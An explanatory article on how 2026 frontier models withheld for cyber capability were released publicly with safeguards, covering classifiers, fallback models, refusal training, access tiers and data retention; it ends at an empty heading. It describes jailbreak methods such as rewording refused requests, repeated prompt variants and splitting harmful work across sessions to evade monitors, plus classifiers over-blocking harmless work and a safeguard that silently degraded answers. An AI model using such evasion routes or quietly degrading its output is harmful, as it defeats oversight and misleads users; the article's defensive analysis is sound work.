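# Misuse uplift that remains when a withheld AI model is released with safeguards

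## What is a public version of a withheld AI model?

A public version of a withheld AI model is a release for everyone, derived from a model that the developer otherwise gives only to vetted users because others could use it to do harm. The developer adds safeguards to block the dangerous uses and leaves the model's other abilities available. The main cases date from 2026 and concern cybersecurity. AI models had become so good at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them that two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, stopped offering those skills to the general public. How much the public version can still help an attacker depends first on how the developer made it.

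The central case comes from Anthropic, which announced the large language model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations for defensive security work. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners only. Anthropic called them "the same underlying model", with some safeguards lifted for Mythos 5. This appears to mean that both use the same weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine what it can do. The two products differ in the safeguards around those weights and in who has access.

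Fable 5 is not, strictly, Mythos Preview with guardrails added. Anthropic said in April that it planned to make models of Mythos Preview's class generally available one day, but not Mythos Preview itself. It rated the successor, Mythos 5, "comparable to, or somewhat stronger than" Mythos Preview in most cases. So in June the public received, with guardrails, roughly the level of ability that Anthropic had withheld nine weeks earlier.

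### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview largely because of cybersecurity concerns, according to the model's *System Card* (2026), which reports its abilities and risks. Staff began using an early version on 24 February. In testing, the model found and exploited zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers, in major operating systems and web browsers with little or no human steering.

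Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement, reported thousands of serious flaws and described a few that the software's maintainers had already patched. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to go from ordinary user access to full control of a machine.

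Controlled tests also supported the decision, though less strongly than the flaws in real, heavily reviewed software. Anthropic gave the model 50 categories of crash in the browser Firefox 147 and told it to turn them into working exploits, over 250 trials. The model exploited four distinct bugs, while Claude Opus 4.6, previously the company's best model, could exploit only one, and not reliably. The tests left out Firefox's process sandbox and other defences, so a success did not amount to breaking into a real user's browser. Outside testers also had the model attack simulated networks. It completed an attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated ten hours or more, but the simulated networks lacked many of the defensive tools found on real ones. It failed on a simulation of industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

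Anthropic chose to withhold the model because of concerns about cyberattacks, though no rule required it to. The company said the decision did not stem from the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for matching safeguards to catastrophic risks. Under that policy, it judged catastrophic risks to be low overall, including those from chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic instead shared the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. It expected other developers, some of them less careful, to reach the same level before long, and wanted defenders to use the head start to find and fix flaws. Eleven organisations joined Anthropic at the launch, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits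 and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It monitored what partners did with the model but did not block their requests. By 2 June, when Anthropic published *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and the company was adding about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so.

Anthropic also said in April that before it could make a model of this class available to everyone, it needed safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs", which it would first refine on a less capable Claude Opus model. In June it restated the condition as safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse reliably, and announced that it had met this condition. The April announcement set no numerical threshold, such as a share of attacks blocked or a number of hours for which expert testers must fail, and Anthropic itself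 judged whether its standard had been met. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) highlighted how quickly the model went from having no adequate safeguards to having a public version, in less than three months.

### Ways to derive a public version

For Fable 5, Anthropic kept the model's weights the same and added safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers check users' requests. When a classifier flags a request, for example about cybersecurity, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The full model answers all other requests. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no such substitution, and Anthropic says Fable 5 performs effectively as well as Mythos 5 in those sessions.

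Instead of relying on an outside filter, a developer can train the model itself to refuse more requests. The public then gets a variant whose weights differ somewhat from those of the restricted model. This training mainly changes which requests the model will answer. It does not reliably remove the model's ability to answer the others, so a user who finds the right way to ask may still get an answer.

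A developer can also release a less capable model instead. Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to try out safeguards, as it had promised. Anthropic said the model's cyber skills were less advanced than Mythos Preview's, and that it had experimented with selectively reducing those skills during training. Opus 4.7 is better thought of as a substitute for the withheld model than as a version of it, because Anthropic did not present it as a cut-down copy. An early precedent is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in stages in 2019, starting with smaller versions and ending with the full model in November. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, attributes that delay to general precaution about the effects of text on demand, and contrasts it with the specific danger of zero-day exploits in 2026.

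The choice between releasing a weaker model and releasing the withheld model with safeguards matters most when the safeguards fail. Someone who gets past a weaker model's safeguards still has only a weaker model, while someone who gets past all the safeguards on Fable 5 reaches the same model that vetted partners use to hunt for zero-days. Anthropic's method did not remove that ability. Anthropic acknowledged at launch that without safeguards, Fable 5's abilities in areas like cybersecurity could cause serious damage.

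The next pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, are the same model but scored differently on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding by AI agents. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 ran with its public safeguards on, and where they intervened, an Opus model finished the task. Anthropic thinks this likely lowered Fable 5.1's score.

Leaving the weights alone also helps the developer, which can then change what the public can use the model for by changing the filters. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began to let the public search for software vulnerabilities. Requests to write exploits for them, do penetration testing (attacking a system with permission, to find its weak points), or scan compiled programs for flaws still go to Opus models.

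### GPT-6 Astra and the question of Google

OpenAI made a similar division in September. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for grading dangerous abilities. A model reaches that level if it can, without human intervention, find zero-days of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems and develop working exploits for them. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target given only a high-level goal.

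OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it built working exploit chains from previously unknown flaws in both. On an internal benchmark of 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, it also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws that were not part of the test. The Critical rating required stronger safeguards both during development and before release, and OpenAI delayed parts of the development and release while it built them. The rating was a more formal trigger than the one behind Anthropic's decision in April.

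OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public on 3 September. Two days earlier, Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that only a limited group of testers would get the model's full power. The public model refuses advanced cyber tasks that those testers could get done, and OpenAI planned to extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Much of the restriction comes from the model's training, and classifiers add a further layer. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

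OpenAI did not specify in either post whether Daybreak Blue users get the public weights with a looser boundary or a separately trained variant. It said that its published exploit results came from Astra with Daybreak Blue access, not the default configuration. The results therefore show what a vetted user can obtain, but give little evidence of what a member of the public can.

It is less clear whether Google keeps a stronger configuration from the public. Google joined Glasswing as a launch partner, and its Gemini 4 Carbon is listed beside GPT-6 Astra in the benchmark table of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The table's cybersecurity rows include a score for GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised OpenAI model, but none for Gemini, and they are not evidence either way.

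### Terms

Uplift is how much more harm a malicious user can do with a model than with the other tools available to them. A fraudster who already writes convincing emails gains little from a model that writes them too, while someone who could never turn a software flaw into a working exploit gains a lot from a model that lets them do it.

The baseline for measuring uplift is the set of other tools an attacker could use. Anthropic's explanation of uplift gives internet search engines as an example, but an attacker can also use other AI models. If one of those already finds a given flaw just as cheaply, Fable 5 adds no uplift on that task, however capable it is. Leaving available tools out of the baseline makes any model look more dangerous, so a claim about uplift is hard to interpret without knowing the baseline.

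Residual uplift is the misuse uplift that remains once the safeguards are in place. Suppose an attacker asks for an exploit that Mythos 5 would write in full. Fable 5's classifiers catch the request, and Opus 4.8 answers instead with a general account of the flaw. Whatever that account adds to what the attacker could have got elsewhere is residual uplift, even though every safeguard worked as designed.

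Dual-use cyber work is useful to both attackers and defenders. Both need to find a flaw, for example, before they can exploit or fix it. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic sorted cyber requests by how often people make them for harmless reasons. Developing a computer worm almost never has a legitimate purpose. Developing an exploit sometimes does but could cause great harm, and looking for vulnerabilities is common and often benign. In April, the company planned to make capable public models block prohibited uses such as worms, and block exploit development and similar work in many or most cases.

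A jailbreak, or bypass, is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. For example, a user whose request for attack code is refused might reword it until the model provides the code. In red-teaming, authorised testers try to break the safeguards to measure and improve them. Anthropic's red-teaming of Fable 5 included a bug bounty in which outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for jailbreaks.

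### Releases from April to November 2026

- 7 April: Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing partners only.
- 16 April: Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that the company would use it to test guardrails against cyberattacks.
- 9 June: Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, its first model of the Mythos class to go on general release, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reported. Mythos 5 went to vetted partners. Anthropic soon suspended both under a US government directive and later restored them.
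- 1 September: Anthropic replaced the pair with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described the restricted model's users as vetted partners in areas like cybersecurity and the life sciences.
- 3 September: OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, with its most advanced cyber abilities reserved for testers.
- 5 November: OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for vulnerability research, made the news in Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*.
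- 9 November: Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to all users and Mythos 5.2 to authorised organisations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes one underlying model, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for the Mythos version.
- 17 November: OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, for demanding professional work, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), of the same date, again covers evaluations for the Critical level of cybersecurity.

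## How do refusal training, classifiers and fallback limit the public version?

Because Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share their weights, most of the limits on the public version come from the classifiers and fallback around the model. Anthropic also trained the model to decline dangerous requests, but both versions share that training. OpenAI built more of GPT-6 Astra's limits into the model itself.

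### One request through Fable 5

Suppose someone using the Claude app asks Fable 5 to write an exploit for a flaw in a web server. While the model processes the request, it computes activations, the internal numbers it uses to build its answer. A small detector called a probe checks those activations for signs of misuse. According to Anthropic's system card for the two models, the probe screens all traffic and sends anything suspicious to a classifier, a separate language model trained for the job. The system then combines both results to decide whether to block the conversation.

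Screening in two stages saves computing power. The probe adds little computation because the model computes the activations anyway, whereas running a second language model on every conversation would take a lot. The probe can raise many false alarms, since each one only leads to a closer check by the classifier. The weakness is that the classifier never checks a harmful request that the probe fails to flag.

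Anthropic modelled this design on its earlier constitutional classifiers, whose training data follows a written set of rules called a constitution. To train the cyber classifiers, it collected rule-breaking exchanges and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. It then repeatedly added new attacks from its automated red-teaming systems. The data favours long tasks that the model carries out in many steps by itself, because Anthropic thinks such tasks make widespread abuse possible.

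The classifiers check both the user's requests and the model's output throughout a conversation. Anthropic tested them on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known flaws in the V8 engine into working exploits. Each attempt could run for up to 300 turns. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns, so the full model can do part of a task before the safeguards block it. That early work may not be worth much. In a set of cyber tests that used outright blocking instead of fallback, Anthropic found that Fable 5 made no progress. Nobody tried to evade the safeguards in those tests.

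If the system blocks the request for a web-server exploit, the app sends it to the most recent Claude Opus model, which at launch was Opus 4.8, and tells the user which model replied. By default, developers who use Fable 5 through the Messages API instead get only a refusal with a reason and a category. They can program their software to try another model, or they can turn on automatic fallback. In some other Claude interfaces, fallback is always on.

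Anthropic prefers fallback to a bare refusal because Opus 4.8 is capable and most people would rather have its answer than none. That capability also means that fallback reduces the help an attacker gets but does not eliminate it. With safeguards off, Opus 4.8 captured an average of 5.56 of the 16 capability flags that ExploitBench uses to mark progress towards a full exploit, compared with 10.75 for Mythos 5. Opus 4.8 also has its own cyber safeguards, which apply to the requests it receives through fallback. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 provides no uplift over Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks because the classifiers fired consistently in all its cyber tests, a conclusion that holds only as long as they keep firing.

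The developer's choice of fallback model therefore limits what a blocked user can get. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it kept Opus 4.8 as the fallback for cyber requests, although it had a newer model, Opus 5. In a test on open-source software, Opus 5 reached the top grade, hijacking a program's control flow, on four targets, while Opus 4.8 had not reached it on any.

Telling users about a fallback also has a drawback, as Anthropic found in the first days after launch. One of the new safeguards covers work that could speed up the development of frontier AI models, such as building systems for training them. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported that this safeguard at first degraded the quality of answers without telling the user, and that Anthropic switched to a visible fallback after an intense backlash. In an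 apology quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic explained that invisible safeguards can have a narrower target and produce very few false positives, while visible ones are easier to work around, so keeping them robust means blocking more harmless requests, at least until the classifiers improve.

Another classifier screens for distillation, which is training a competing model on a model's answers to copy its abilities. Flagged requests go to Opus 4.8 because Anthropic fears that a copy could spread near-frontier abilities without the safeguards.

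### Four categories of cyber request

After Fable 5 returned to service in July, Anthropic published a list of what its cyber classifiers should and should not block. The list sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware or other malware; sabotaging power or water systems; moving stolen data out of its owner's control | Block all requests |
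| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; developing exploits; finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find; scanning publicly accessible systems; testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
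| Benign use | Writing secure code; managing patches; analysing logs | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

Prohibited uses are far more useful to attackers than to defenders. Defenders regularly practise some of them, such as evading detection or moving data out of a network, but Anthropic prohibits these because they can do great harm and are common in real attacks.

Security professionals routinely do high-risk dual-use work. A penetration tester does the same things as an intruder, and the difference is who is doing them and whether the system's owner agreed. A classifier has access only to the conversation, so it cannot check a user's claim to have permission. Anthropic therefore blocks the whole category on Fable 5 and sends professionals to its verification programmes.

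Low-risk dual-use work tends to help defenders more than attackers. In this category, Anthropic divides the search for software flaws according to what an attacker could already do with other tools. If many widely available models can find a flaw, Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find it too, so that someone can fix it. It wants to block searches for very complex flaws that normally only top experts can identify. This principle follows directly from the idea of uplift, but it is difficult to apply. Nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until someone has found it, so a classifier has to guess from the request. Which searches should be blocked also changes whenever a competitor releases a better model.

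For Fable 5.1, Anthropic set a rule that is easier to apply. It allows searches of source code, the text that programmers write, but not of compiled programs. Anthropic reasons that people who search compiled programs are more often attackers, who lack the source code, while defenders usually have it. This argument is weaker for open-source software such as OpenBSD, FFmpeg and the Linux kernel, whose source code anyone can read. For those programs, most of the protection has to come from the block on writing exploits.

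The cyber classifiers' four categories do not cover fraud and scams that involve no malware, theft from cryptocurrency wallets, or ways around the tests that websites use to keep out bots. Separate classifiers block some of this activity, and Anthropic does not consider all of it harmful.

### The safety margin

No classifier separates harmful from harmless requests perfectly. In an invented example, a classifier scores 1,000 cyber-related requests, 20 harmful and 980 harmless, from 0 to 100 by how likely each is to be harmful. The developer chooses the score at which blocking starts.

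| Block at a score of | Harmful requests blocked (of 20) | Harmless requests blocked (of 980) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 or more | 14 | 10 |
| 50 or more | 18 | 60 |
| 20 or more | 19 | 250 |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 50 catches four more harmful requests and blocks 50 more harmless ones. Lowering it again, to 20, catches one more harmful request and blocks another 190 harmless ones, so 250 of the 269 blocked requests are harmless. A developer might still choose that setting if a single harmful request could lead to very serious damage.

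The safety margin is the band of probably harmless requests that the developer blocks in this way. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the margin for Fable 5 as much larger than in any earlier launch. The company expected this to frustrate users, but accepted that in order to make the model's other abilities widely available. It also wanted to launch soon. According to the system card, Anthropic put robustness and coverage first and left improvements in precision until after the release.

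A wide margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. In the invented example, a trick of wording might lower a harmful request's score from 90 to 60, which would get it past a threshold of 80 but not one of 20. At the lower threshold, the same trick helps only with requests that originally scored below 50, most of which are harmless. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it reaches only into the safety margin. The margin doesn't protect against a trick that makes even the most harmful requests look innocent.

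A developer can reduce false positives by moving the classifier's threshold, or by retraining the classifier so that harmful and harmless requests get more clearly different scores. Anthropic retrained its biology classifier in August, after rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulting experts and producing new training data. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. A laxer classifier would also produce fewer fallbacks, but Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research.

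### What the classifiers cost users

Anthropic reported at launch that, on average, less than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. That figure includes correct blocks as well as mistaken ones, so it is not a false-positive rate. It also averages over all users, many of whom never mention security or biology, so someone who works in either field could trigger the classifiers far more often. Understanding AI judged Fable 5's filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model, and gave the question "What is protein?" as an example.

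In July, a new cyber classifier began flagging harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic, which had trained it in response to a reported bypass, acknowledged the increase but did not say how large it was. These false positives affect many more people than the blocks on penetration testing do, because ordinary debugging can look a lot like a search for security flaws.

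In practice, Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer purely defensive sessions than Fable 5's, though still more than Opus 5's. Anthropic measured this on cyber-related traffic sampled from two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, using a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. On defensive searches for flaws in source code, Fable 5.1 did about as well as Opus 5 had at its launch. Anthropic kept a wider safety margin on Fable 5.1 than on Opus 5 because its underlying model is more capable.

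The classifiers still flagged essentially every example in a test set of prohibited and high-risk dual-use requests. Fewer false positives with no drop in detection of the harmful examples suggest a better classifier rather than a higher threshold. A fixed test set is weaker evidence of how the classifiers handle carefully disguised requests.

The safeguards still affected ordinary work and probably lowered Fable 5.1's score on the Terminal-Bench 4.0 coding test. Anthropic kept strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable 5.2 in November.

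### What refusal training adds

In refusal training, the developer rewards a model for declining dangerous requests and for helping with acceptable ones. The behaviour is then part of the model wherever it runs, with no separate system to install. The model can also respond more flexibly than a filter. If a user asks for an exploit, it might explain the flaw and how to fix it but leave out the attack code. It may still refuse a dangerous request that the classifiers miss. Anthropic uses refusal training on Fable 5 as one of several layers, none of which it considers perfect alone.

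A second layer of safeguards helps less if it misses the same harmful requests as the first. Suppose the refusal training and the classifiers each miss one harmful request in ten. Only one in a hundred gets past both if their misses are unrelated, but one in ten does if they miss the same requests. OpenAI tries to avoid this overlap in biology by training the model's refusals separately from its classifiers.

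Refusal training should not be the only safeguard, because it leaves the harmful ability in the weights and gives the model no way to check who is asking. Anthropic found in tests that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it could not verify. It was also somewhat more likely than recent Claude models to give undesirable answers to single harmful requests. The public uses the same model as Fable 5.1, with added classifiers that were not part of these tests.

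Anthropic's public and vetted versions share a model, so training it to refuse all work on flaws and exploits would also have blocked the company's vetted partners. On ExploitBench, with the safeguards off, Mythos 5 exploited more than half of the 41 flaws to run code of its choice. Its training did not make it refuse that work, so the classifiers have to block it on Fable 5.

Classifiers are also easier to change than the main model. When Anthropic learned of the bypass in June, it had a new classifier ready within weeks. Retraining the main model could have changed how it behaves on everything else.

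### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI put more work into the model's own refusals for GPT-6 Astra than for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, where it had mainly strengthened the safeguards around the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training Astra to refuse tasks that the company's cyber policy forbids, partly in simulated working environments based on real cyber-related use. OpenAI wanted the model to avoid harmful actions as well as harmful answers, since an agent can do damage without writing anything objectionable to the user. It also trained Astra to resist jailbreak attempts, including ones written by automated attackers.

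OpenAI then tested the model without the product's surrounding safeguards. On a fixed set of cyber jailbreak prompts, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacker models had written the prompts to get past earlier GPT models, so the improvement would probably be smaller on new attacks. OpenAI partly guarded against this by taking half the prompts from an attacker model it had not used to produce training data. About one prompt in twelve still worked on Astra, and a real attacker can make repeated attempts.

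OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary to higher-risk accounts, ruling out most of the dual-use work that the standard boundary allows. The same model can therefore refuse more for one user than for another. Refusal training with a single fixed boundary cannot vary refusals in this way.

Separate monitors check Astra's conversations in two stages, much like those on Fable 5. A fast classifier flags anything related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. A language model trained for the purpose then identifies the kind of threat, if any, in the response and blocks high-risk responses. In higher-risk settings, OpenAI also uses classifiers that read Astra's activations while it writes. If these suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer, runs another check, and either blocks the rest or lets it continue.

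The monitors are stricter than the model because, according to OpenAI, they also restrict higher-risk dual-use help that the model is not trained to refuse. Its cybersecurity examples, which apply to users outside its trusted access programme, are large-scale searches for flaws by AI agents and the development of chained exploits, which combine several flaws. OpenAI says these monitors stop the response, whereas Anthropic's apps would pass the request to an older model.

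OpenAI's tests of defensive work suggest how much these safeguards limit the public version. With standard access, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a flaw is real. With Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. On cyber red-teaming tasks, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. OpenAI did not separate the effect of the model's refusals from that of the monitors. The tasks were meant to represent useful defensive work, so the low figures for standard access reflect help lost to defenders as much as a barrier to attackers.

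Before the launch, OpenAI warned that the safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately intends and might slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and some that do not seem related to cybersecurity. Some of these interruptions come from a separate monitor that checks whether the model is acting outside its user's instructions, not whether the user is malicious.

Both companies' classifiers work best when the harm is visible within one conversation. OpenAI's analysis of possible attacks includes a user who does something harmful by combining individually permissible steps across different sessions, accounts and tools. A monitor that checks only one of those steps may find nothing to block. For users it considers high risk, OpenAI has widened the context that its monitors analyze.

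## What do access tiers, monitoring and data retention add?

Because a classifier cannot verify who is asking, Anthropic and OpenAI check the identity of security professionals and loosen the safeguards for those who pass. A classifier that checks one conversation at a time also has no record of what the same person asked earlier or from another account, so both companies have designed systems that look for patterns across many requests. Classifiers may also miss jailbreaks that nobody has reported yet, so both companies prepare to investigate new jailbreaks quickly and repair the safeguards.

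### Anthropic's access tiers

Everyone can use Fable with its classifiers on. At first, only Project Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program loosened the safeguards on some Opus and Sonnet models for other security professionals, but it did not include Mythos until October, when Anthropic also split the programme into three tiers. Every tier covers Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, according to the programme's help page, *Cyber Verification Program*. The tier determines which kinds of work the safeguards allow.

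| Tier | Who can apply | What Anthropic asks for | What the tier allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Photo ID and possibly a live selfie, plus registration details for an organisation; a description of the work | Analysing malware, responding to intrusions, confirming that reported flaws are real |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Business verification, evidence of professional testing work, and background checks on staff | Penetration testing, building offensive tools, developing exploits |
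| Specialized Access | Organisations only, up to 25 users | An in-depth review with the US government, and proof of authority to test critical systems | Testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and research into the most severe techniques |

Anthropic bans some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass data destruction. It also keeps its biology safeguards on for everyone in the programme.

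Since the October change, an independent researcher with a passport and a paid subscription can apply for Defense Access, which allows use of the restricted model, Mythos 5.2. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Defense Access does not include exploit development, which the Glasswing partners got in June and which now requires Red Team Access. For an attacker, the most important barrier is now between those two tiers rather than between the public version, Fable, and Mythos.

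Anthropic asks for more evidence at that barrier. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past year. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check itself, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. It relies on the organisation's own attestation for several security controls, including background checks and control of outgoing network traffic.

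Genuine applicants can still fail Anthropic's verification. According to an earlier October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page, the company considers the risk that someone will divert the model's abilities or force an organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Glasswing members move into the Specialized tier without a new review for current models.

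Approval normally covers only work on the organisation's own systems. A firm needs separate permission to use the model for clients, and usually its staff operate the model and the client receives only a finished report. Without these limits, an approved firm could give the model to customers Anthropic had never vetted.

Biology has a separate access route, the Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic said in September that the programme lets professionals use Mythos 5.1 with safeguards adapted to research and development, while the cyber safeguards stay in place. Access for one field therefore doesn't unlock help with the other, such as exploits for a biologist or biological viruses for a penetration tester. Anthropic initially limited Mythos 5.1 to US organisations and was working with the government to admit others, including some abroad.

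### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's equivalent, formerly Trusted Access for Cyber, is now part of a set of security products called Daybreak. It has two tiers above standard access. Individuals and organisations can apply for Daybreak Blue, which is meant for defensive work such as analysing malware and confirming that a fix works. Only organisations can apply for Daybreak Red, which covers authorised attacks on systems and controlled research into flaws. OpenAI says the effect of each tier depends on the model.

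| Model | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval for this model |

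These terms are stricter than OpenAI's launch results might suggest. The high scores on exploit tasks came from Astra with Daybreak Blue. But individual Blue members now get Astra with standard safeguards, so their results would presumably be much closer to the low scores for standard access. OpenAI says it is working to extend reduced refusals on Astra to Blue.

Individual applicants must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. They go through a government ID check and the kind of "know your customer" screening that banks use, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a physical security key, a small device that holds a sign-in credential nobody can copy to another machine. Members who turn off the extra account security or no longer have a qualifying key lose OpenAI's approval and must verify their identity again and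 reapply. For GPT-6 Cyber, an organisation using OpenAI's programming interface must also send its requests from approved internet addresses.

Even for an approved user, the looser safeguards stay off until someone enables them, and OpenAI forbids organisations from offering them to customers. OpenAI acknowledges in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that the identity and use checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". It relies on these checks together with its other safeguards, some of which stay on for both tiers.

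### Reviewing traffic across requests

Identity checks cover the people who ask for looser safeguards. To catch misuse by everyone else, a developer needs to compare many requests, so somebody has to store them. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it required 30-day retention of prompts and answers for all models of this class, including on other companies' cloud platforms. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. The rule affected businesses with "zero data retention" agreements, under which Anthropic discarded their data after processing it.

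Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives examples of misuse that a check on a single request could miss. One is an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets through. If each variation independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. But 300 similar requests from one account stand out in stored traffic. The other examples are state espionage and data extortion campaigns, in which individual requests may look like ordinary work.

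Anthropic had seen misuse of this kind by September. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports "substantial evidence" of attempted misuse of AI models, from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks. Some cases involved credentials stolen from business customers. A thief using a real company's account can look legitimate in any one conversation, but a sudden change in what the account does, or when, may reveal the theft. Anthropic did not report how many cases there were or how many it had caught through retained data, so the announcement is better evidence that the policy is needed than that it works.

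By default, no Anthropic employee can read retained data. Automated systems scan it, and if they flag something, a small group of approved reviewers can look at it through a controlled route. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. Anthropic does not use the data to train new models, and deletes it after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

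Many businesses still could not accept the rule, especially banks, hospitals and law firms with duties of confidentiality. Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the models, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026). In August OpenAI previewed a way to look for patterns across requests without giving its staff access to customers' content. Anthropic announced its own alternative within weeks.

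Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer keeps the data in cloud storage it controls. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials, and send any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate. This arrangement suits a bank that fears a rogue employee, but if the customer itself is dishonest, the flags tip off the attacker. It is unclear from Anthropic's announcement whether the company also receives the flags.

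OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) is clearer on this point. In its system, Private Safety Processing, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI gets only its category and severity. OpenAI can use that information to act against the account without reading the content. A customer who thinks the decision is wrong can share the relevant conversations in an appeal. OpenAI requires this monitoring for any GPT-6 Cyber project that otherwise keeps no data.

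Although Anthropic argues for retention, it also lets eligible businesses use Fable with zero retention until the new system is ready. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a policy page that includes the November models, describes this as a temporary arrangement for the businesses' own internal applications. Organisations with such an exemption can also use every model in the Cyber Verification Program, including Mythos, with zero retention for internal work. Anthropic may therefore be unable to review past traffic from some of the users with the loosest cyber safeguards. These users are probably established companies with little reason to attack anyone, but rogue staff and stolen credentials remain risks, and stored traffic is particularly useful for detecting both.

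The classifiers and Anthropic's enforcement systems still apply to these customers, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption if it finds misuse. It can narrow or end any organisation's access to the Cyber Verification Program at any time, and using the programme to serve customers without approval is grounds for removal. OpenAI can also keep a suspicious account open but apply its stricter refusal boundary to it.

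### Responding to new jailbreaks

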